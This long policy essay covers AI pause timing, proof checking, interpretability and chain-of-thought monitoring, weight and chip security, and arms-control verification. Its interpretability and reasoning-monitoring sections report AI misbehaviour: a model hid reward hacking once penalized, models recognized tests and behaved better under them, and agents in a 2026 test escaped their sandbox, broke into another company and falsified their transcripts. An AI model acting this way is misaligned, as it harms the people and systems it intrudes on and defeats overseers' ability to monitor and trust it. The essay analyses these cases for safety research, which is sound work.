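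Bostrom's and Gan's models also differ on how dangerous the AI is during a pause. In Bostrom's models, the risk of an AI catastrophe comes when developers launch the system, so the harm of a late pause is that people keep dying of other causes. He also finds that if the world becomes more dangerous in the meantime, this favors a shorter pause. In Gan's model, a capable AI is a danger every month it operates. A late pause makes more sense if the lab can contain the system while studying it. If the system might escape or be stolen first, more of the safety work has to come earlier.

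Bostrom also models safety tests. With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. The chance of failing each test equals the system's remaining risk, so a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 90% chance of passing each one. Such tests can expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help if the developers are willing to delay when the system keeps failing.

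Either kind of pause could backfire. Bostrom warns that an early pause might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, or that development might move to the military or to less careful countries. Chips and better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

This jump makes AI safer in Gan's model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab has more compute afterward and passes through the dangerous levels faster. This result depends on the assumption that a capability gain is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If rushed gains are more dangerous, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider, the jump could raise the risk.

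### Whose lives count

Bostrom prefers short delays partly because he considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended aging and kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then give them longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is about 40.

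Waiting can be better than either choice if safety research is lowering the risk. In his basic timing model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is people's present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the formula's results for a few cases.

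| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is most worthwhile when safety research makes steady, moderate progress. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes low, and if it is very slow, too many people die while waiting for a small improvement in safety.

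In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says that he is leaving them for later work and that the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which question to publish on first, and fears that policymakers will take the answer literally.

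Leaving out future generations greatly shortens the best wait before launching AI. Suppose the only goal is to avoid extinction, and the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1% (an invented figure). The best time to launch is then when the AI risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + *r*). If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is 0.9%, compared with 19% when future generations are left out. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about 38 years instead of nine. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it, if one counts every death during the delay and the other counts only extinction.

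The results also depend on how much a very long life is worth. Bostrom's basic model treats 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. When he instead assumes that extra years gradually matter less, the waits get longer but the overall pattern stays the same. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion using what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build such AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated. The benefits could outweigh the loss from extinction only if there is no upper limit on how good life can get.

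Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes that developers at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

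## Checking AI's work and reading its internals

How long AI development should wait for safety research depends on how quickly that research makes AI safer. To measure this, researchers have to check whether AI's work is correct and whether a model is pursuing the goals its developers intended. Mathematics had a good checking tool before AI could do important work in the field. Most other fields had no such tool, and the tools for reading a model's internal activity still lag behind the models.

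### A checker that came first

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn designed one of the first, Automath, in 1967. Lean, now the best-known checker in AI mathematics, began as a Microsoft research project in 2013.

Mathematicians wanted proof checkers because human proofs were getting too long to review. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. A journal appointed twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not verify all of the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a form that proof checkers could verify, which took until 2014.

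Someone using Lean first writes the theorem and its definitions in Lean's formal language. A person or an AI then uses any method to look for a proof, and Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a short list of rules. To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel replaces each number with its definition (2 is "the number after 1", and so on) and applies the definition of addition until the two sides are identical.

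Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. A bad search program may fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false one accepted as long as the kernel is sound. So it doesn't matter whether a proof came from a famous mathematician or from an AI that made thousands of wrong guesses first. Finding a proof can take years, while checking the finished version usually takes minutes or hours.

Lean complements AI mathematics and has also sped up its progress. The kernel checks proofs automatically, so developers can use it to reward a model for correct ones, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, its 2024 system for solving competition problems. Faster progress is mostly welcome in pure mathematics, though AI has also produced machine-checked results on encryption that could help attackers.

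### What the checker leaves to people

A kernel can have bugs. Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, points out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a proof of a false statement. An honest mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but an AI that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof might learn to exploit one. Xena therefore recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Useful tests include running a second, independent checker and looking for added axioms, since an author can "prove" anything by assuming it.

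The formal statement may also differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers, and someone who forgets this may prove a theorem they didn't intend. More seriously, if someone defines a "safe program" so strictly that no program qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that every safe program always gives the right answer, and also a proof that every safe program always gives the wrong one.

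In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena, three papers, all without Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that checking proofs in Lean prevents mistakes. If retractions were equally likely for both kinds of paper, all three would still come from the group without Lean code about one time in six (0.55³), and more often if one error caused all three.

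### How quickly people accepted the new proofs

One of OpenAI's results concerned Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A model proved that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for half a century without such a proof.

OpenAI asked a committee of five outside experts to check the proof. Lausson reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026) that the committee concentrated first on the Lean version and left the 1,147 written pages for later. Douglas, Gross and colleagues said on November 3, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that they were checking whether the Lean version's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They had finished with the first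 submission by November 25, about a month after OpenAI announced the proof.

The computer had already checked the proof's steps, so the committee could spend that month on the hard part, which was deciding whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it had announced. Douglas and colleagues found that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. Lean can't detect missing credit, since a formal proof doesn't record where its ideas came from.

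OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, also came with a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the published claim was narrower than the announcement suggested. The public can therefore still have the wrong idea of what a checked proof establishes.

Checkers are also useful for old proofs that are too long for any one person to review. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, and its proof fills about 15,000 pages. Mathematicians announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but they did not finish repairing one gap until 2004. Walter Feit and John Thompson's 1963 proof of the odd-order theorem, an early part of the classification, filled about 255 pages. Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked version of it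 in 2012, after six years of work.

The 325 or so papers that OpenAI released with Lean code suggest that AI has made such work much cheaper, as IFP expected, but they don't show that verifying a power grid's software would be equally quick. Mathematicians had agreed for decades on the statement of the odd-order theorem, but nobody has a complete formal description of what all the software in a power grid should do. Writing that description may become the slowest part of the work.

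### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Most research has nothing like Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. A chemist who gets a promising idea from an AI model still has to make the compound, and a doctor still has to run the trial. If AI speeds up only the earlier stages of research, testing and checking become the bottleneck.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 for reading, planning and writing and 40 for experiments. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 46 days, which is only 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. If the laboratory uses the saved time to start more projects, it also needs more experiments, and the backlog of experiments grows.

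A list of ideas does harm only when people act on them before anyone has tested them. Companies are more likely to do this when they are competing, as they are in AI research.

Checking is especially difficult in AI safety research, where even experts may disagree about what would count as success. This also makes it hard to tell whether an AI model could do the checking. Suppose researchers show a model 50 pairs of safety proposals, and in 30 pairs it picks the one that experts prefer. A model that guessed at random would do at least that well about one time in ten, so the result would be little evidence that the model can judge proposals. A larger test would reduce the effect of luck, but if the experts often disagreed, it would still be uncertain which proposals were better.

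IFP argued that AI capabilities grow fastest where testing is quick. Researchers can see the effect of a faster training method immediately in a benchmark score, but it is far harder for them to measure whether an idea would keep a much more powerful model honest. If AI speeds up both capability and safety research, as it has begun to do at the leading companies, it will probably speed up capability research more. Capabilities could then get further ahead of safety, even if a company divided the extra AI labor equally between them.

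### What interpretability would let developers verify

An AI model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, which change with every word it reads or writes. Training produces the patterns in these numbers, and nobody designs them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind a model's abilities. The paper defines understanding by what it lets people do, such as predict how a model will respond to any input.

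One image model recognized fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A test on similar photographs wouldn't reveal this, because the fingers would be there too. The equivalent worry for a language model is that it gives honest answers only because it recognizes a test. Interpretability might show whether this is happening. It might also reveal a dangerous ability that the model hides, or a bad habit that training has concealed but not removed.

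Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that interpretability research was in a race with model capability. He thought a reliable "MRI for AI" might be five to ten years away, but that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses" could exist by 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei also wanted democracies to build up a lead in AI so that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability before building more powerful systems. This works only if the country in the lead is willing to wait.

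### The main methods

Sharkey and colleagues describe two general approaches. In the first, researchers choose a concept, such as deception, and look for it inside the model. They record the model's activations on examples with and without deception and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. Probes take little compute to run, but they find correlations, so if all the deceptive examples are about money, a probe may learn to detect money instead of deception.

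The second approach, reverse engineering, starts from the network and asks what its parts do. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder describes a list of activations *x* as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary *D*. In a simple version, training looks for the dictionary and the pattern strengths *f* that minimize

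‖*x* − *Df*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of the entries in *f*)

The first term penalizes reconstructing the activations poorly. The second penalizes using many patterns at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each pattern, guess what it represents, and test the guess by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

Newer tools translate activations more directly into words. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in a model's middle layers would affect its later output, and uses this to list the concepts those layers represent. For example, a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas may represent "Texas" before it outputs "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds such intermediate steps more reliably, mostly by discarding noisy data.

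Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions of a model's activations. One copy of the model learns to turn activations into text, and another learns to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activations closely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods confirmed the findings.

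That confirmation matters because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A sentence could contain a false detail that the second copy learns to ignore. Both halves start as copies of the model they will explain, so developers can't train them until that model exists.

Any of these methods can find meaning that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics turned up brain activity apparently related to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues report that several interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives. An obvious first test is to run the same method on an untrained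 network.

### Anthropic lowers its sights

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misbehavior that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of misbehavior that has already happened. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

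According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is going well enough that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on it. These monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

How reliable a monitor needs to be depends on how its alarms are used. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,000 alarms, and only 90 of them would be real. This is useful if people or other AI models can review every alarm. But if the monitor automatically blocked everything it flagged, it would stop about 110 harmless actions for every harmful one.

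The change of plan seems reasonable if capable models are arriving soon, because a partial tool in use may prevent more harm than a complete one that comes years too late. But Amodei's "MRI" was supposed to show that a model has no serious hidden problem, and a monitor that catches some problems can't show that. By this standard, interpretability was behind in the race at the end of 2026.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, is more optimistic that neural networks can be fully explained. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. They had relied largely on an old image model whose last layer made little sense. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret in image models with ordinary later improvements, and that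 most neurons are now understandable in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarizes related evidence from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, so a small share of the activity does most of the work. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their models, whose designs are secret.

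If Cammarata is right, a full explanation may still be possible, and AI agents could do much of the work. But understanding most neurons would not be enough for safety. The few left unexplained might matter most, and a neuron that looks harmless in ordinary text could do something else in a rare situation nobody has examined.

### Reasoning that people can still read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers introduced this chain of thought mainly to improve performance, but it also gave them a safeguard, because a person or another model can check it for bad intentions.

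One reason to expect the written reasoning to be informative is that a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word. On a long problem, it therefore has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the written reasoning is the natural place. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called this a fragile opportunity for safety.

Training can accidentally destroy the safeguard of reading a model's written reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a model often wrote openly about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalized it for writing such thoughts, it kept cheating in many cases but stopped mentioning it.

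A new design could remove readable reasoning by having a model pass activations to itself instead of words. This might make reasoning more efficient, because a word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Researchers at Meta built an experimental model of this kind in 2024. If such models became clearly better, a company that kept readable reasoning would be at a disadvantage.

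The newest evidence suggests that the safeguard is already weakening without such a change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can reason silently doesn't necessarily do so when it misbehaves, but its developers can rely less on its written reasoning to show what it is planning.

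An incident in July 2026 shows the value and the limits of written reasoning. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, OpenAI said that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor existed but wasn't running, as with the nuclear locks.

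Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated, using about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found that about 7% of those it evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Henry points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions the model's activations, and that the investigators could not run the main model again.

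Developers could keep models' reasoning readable until tools for reading activations are reliable enough to replace it as a safeguard. If models that reason silently come first, there will be a period when neither safeguard works well. Companies would probably need to agree to do this, since each could gain by dropping readable reasoning while the others kept it.

### Could testing behavior be enough?

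Some people doubt that interpretability is necessary. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they are safe and effective. Developers can likewise test a model in thousands of realistic situations. Behavior is what ultimately matters, and testing it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting activations correctly.

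This argument is strong when it is applied to ordinary failures. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about three times in 10,000 in similar situations. But at that rate, a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are bad recipes, but not if the model is helping people make weapons.

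The comparison with drugs also fails if a model can recognize a test, since a drug can't. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves once in every 1,000 other situations. In 10,000 tests it would misbehave about once, so the testers would underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten. More tests of the same kind would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

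Models do recognize tests, as the unspoken suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6 show. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind opened the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an earlier case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during Anthropic's safety tests that it seemed to be in one. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns linked to that belief, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so behavioral testing alone would have made it look safer than it was.

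Henry argues that testing fails if a model acts differently when watched, but that reading its activations may still work. That seems right as long as developers don't train the model to pass this check. If they penalize a model whenever a monitor detects deception, it may learn to deceive in ways the monitor misses, as happened in OpenAI's experiment with monitoring a model's written reasoning. Developers who want independent evidence therefore need to keep at least some of their interpretability tools out of training and use them only to check the trained model.

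## Secure chips, data centers and model weights

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still lose control of it if someone copies the weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring. They can also train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes far less computing power than building the model did.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have copied them. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of LLaMA, a language model, with researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but many people had already downloaded them.

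Security added after a leak therefore protects only later models. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every three months, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each one until the company finishes an 18-month security program. The attacker gets six tries and has a 26% chance of stealing at least one model. Starting the program a year earlier would have reduced this to two tries and a 10% chance. A stolen model loses much of its value once open-weight models catch up, but that takes some months, and defenders may not be ready by then.

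### Protecting the weights from theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, defines the five levels usually used to measure security. Each level corresponds to the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
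| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Securing AI Model Weights* reports 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. It is the security company Irregular's summary of a report that its chief executive co-wrote. A thief might bribe an employee, exploit a software flaw or tamper with equipment before delivery, so no single defense is enough.

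Some defenses are simple, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. According to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. A company can also limit how fast data leaves the building. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill a terabyte. A thief could copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. If outgoing traffic were capped at one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and security staff would have a fair chance of noticing. Such a low cap is more practical for a data center that only trains models than for one that sends answers to customers all day.

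Laboratories don't publicly state which level they have reached, so outsiders have to infer it. When Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard in May 2025, the company aimed to stop criminal gangs and most other non-state attackers, but not a state that specifically targeted it. Probably no one can reach Level 5 yet. The first version of a detailed standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo thinks reaching it would take a national effort.

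The same defenses also protect less as attackers improve. Nevo expects AI to make poorly funded attackers more capable, in which case a company that met level 3 in 2024 could fall below it without changing anything.

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 supports this concern. Cathedral, a months-old security startup, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

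Anthropic confirmed the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies still disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

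The agents came in through office software, which a careful company keeps separate from the machines that hold its models, so the intrusion did not test whether the weights were safe from them. But meeting transcripts and messages can be valuable too, because a rival who steals enough know-how about building better models might not need the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is scattered across documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a thief may learn some of it from a glance at a screen.

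### Protecting a model while it runs

A data center can encrypt the weights it stores, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt them to run the model. An administrator, or a hacker with an administrator's access, may then be able to copy them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor reserves a protected area for one program and blocks all other software, including the operating system, from reading it. It also encrypts data passing between protected chips. Nvidia's first AI chip with this feature was the H100, introduced in 2022.

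The owner of the weights still needs to know that a distant machine has this protection switched on. Remote attestation provides the evidence in four steps.

1. During manufacture, the chipmaker puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The owner sends a random number. The chip returns that number and the fingerprint, signed with its secret key.
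4. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights. Someone who steals the disk or loads different software gets only encrypted data.

Attestation guarantees that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is free of flaws or that the model it runs is safe. The guarantee also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might extract it. Attestation is therefore better suited to a company protecting chips in its own building than to a government checking on chips in someone else's.

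A newer method uses a mathematical proof instead of the chip's secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. A provider commits in advance to one model, then proves that this model produced a given answer. This would expose a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker who altered the answers. Anthropic says such proofs could also help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI.

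Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve*, reports that the proofs add an overhead of 70 to 95 times what it takes to run the model, so proving every answer is impractical. Random checks might be enough for some purposes. If a provider used the wrong model for 5% of its answers, checking proofs for 100 randomly chosen answers would detect it with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The same number of checks would probably miss a substitution that affected one answer in 10,000.

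### Checking where exported chips are

The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China. Smugglers get around this by selling the chips to a shell company in a third country, and the company relabels them and ships them to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times finding that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illicitly in three months of 2025.

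A location check combines attestation with timing. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip signs a reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may just be busy. Satellite positioning would be less useful, since its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

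The equipment is cheap compared with the trade it is meant to stop. Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates the software update might cost under $1 million and 100 to 500 servers would be needed at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, not counting the cost of following up suspicious results.

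*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by researchers at Georgetown University's CSET, compares these signals with inventory software, video inspections and other methods. The researchers prefer signals, backed by physical inspections to follow up leads. They expect the system to help investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but think its shortcomings are serious and have received too little attention. Tee and Happel propose one repair, recognizing each chip by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

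The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. At the start of December 2026 it had not become law, but Congress was considering adding it to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

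The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its purpose suggests. It would allow location signals, but also inspections or statements by the companies themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A smuggler's shell company would presumably be willing to sign a false statement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones, so a cheat could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the committee's text. The committee's version also gives the government a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original.

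The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when reporters asked. But researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100 chips, so it is hard to accept that it is infeasible.

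### How long new chips take

A major change to a chip's design typically takes two to three years. Companies release frontier models much faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. At that rate, a company would release 8 to 12 models in the time it takes engineers to add one new protection to a chip's design.

The old chips would also stay in use. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, all new chips have the protection and nobody retires an old one. Half of the computing power would then be protected after one year, and three-quarters after two. That is far faster than the decades a new safety feature takes to spread through the cars on the road, but with the design time included, the whole process would still take four or five years.

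Protections that need only a software update can arrive much sooner. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. IAPS estimates that implementing the checks could take as little as six months. This is a good reason to build protections into chips before anyone has decided to use them, since an unused circuit adds little expense and a missing one may cause a delay of two or three years.

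### The locks on nuclear weapons

The code locks on American nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are a useful precedent. In the 1950s the United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe, some for allied forces to use in a war. Members of Congress who visited in 1960 were alarmed to find allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, about eight years after the first weapons arrived there.

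A locked weapon would not arm until someone entered a code, which commanders would release only with authorization. Many officers disliked the locks because a lost code or faulty lock could leave them with a useless weapon during a war. The all-zero codes that Sandberg mentions were reportedly for Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes at zero until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied this. American missile submarines had no comparable lock until the 1990s.

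Nobody is known to have set off a nuclear weapon without permission while the locks were missing, so the delay did no visible harm. The government also owned every weapon and could add locks later, but an AI company can't add them to a stolen model. The dispute over the all-zero codes points to a problem that better hardware doesn't solve. Attestation can confirm that a lock exists and is switched on, but the people who hold the keys may still care more about speed than security.

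### Who controls the chips, and what the checks miss

A chip that reports its location to a remote authority could one day be controlled by that authority. IAPS's 2024 proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, mentions that regulators might eventually lock or slow chips remotely if the chips gained further controls. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill requires no such controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause answers the objection to this bill but not fears about later laws. Foster plans to propose a stricter law that would require an advanced chip to have a license before it could connect.

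The privacy objection is weaker on technical grounds. A timing signal reveals roughly how far away a chip is and nothing about the data on it, but foreign buyers may still distrust it. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company worries that tracking would drive away customers abroad. For now, customers who left would have to accept much worse chips from suppliers such as Huawei. CSET also recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

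The objection that tracking chips creates false confidence is harder to answer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move chips. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese company renting one that stays in Malaysia. A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, but it may also be under repair or affected by a network fault. If smugglers have taken 1% of a million exported chips and none of those reply, and 5% of the rest are also silent, only about one in six of the 59,500 silent chips has been smuggled. Inspectors could start with those that have been silent for months, but they would still have to check them in person.

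## Verifying agreements to limit AI

A country can track the chips it exports without a rival's consent. But under an agreement to limit AI, each side will want to verify that the others are keeping to it, so the limits they agree to may depend on what they can verify.

The clearest precedent is the nuclear test ban of 1963. The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain apparently all favored a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), which would have ended every test. But they could not agree on how to detect underground tests, so they banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, or about one a week.

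### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the open air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. A test deep underground traps the debris, and the only sign that reaches other countries is a tremor. The first fully contained underground test, Rainier, took place in Nevada in September 1957 and was equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size, so anyone monitoring for tests had to detect a tremor and also work out whether a test or an earthquake had caused it.

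Experts from the West and the Soviet bloc met in Geneva in July 1958 and accepted only one way of telling an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations should first move down. Western experts pointed out that switching a few wires at a station would reverse its reading, so they did not want to rely on stations run by the Soviet Union.

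The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. The conference settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side expected to number about 20 a year and the American side about 100.

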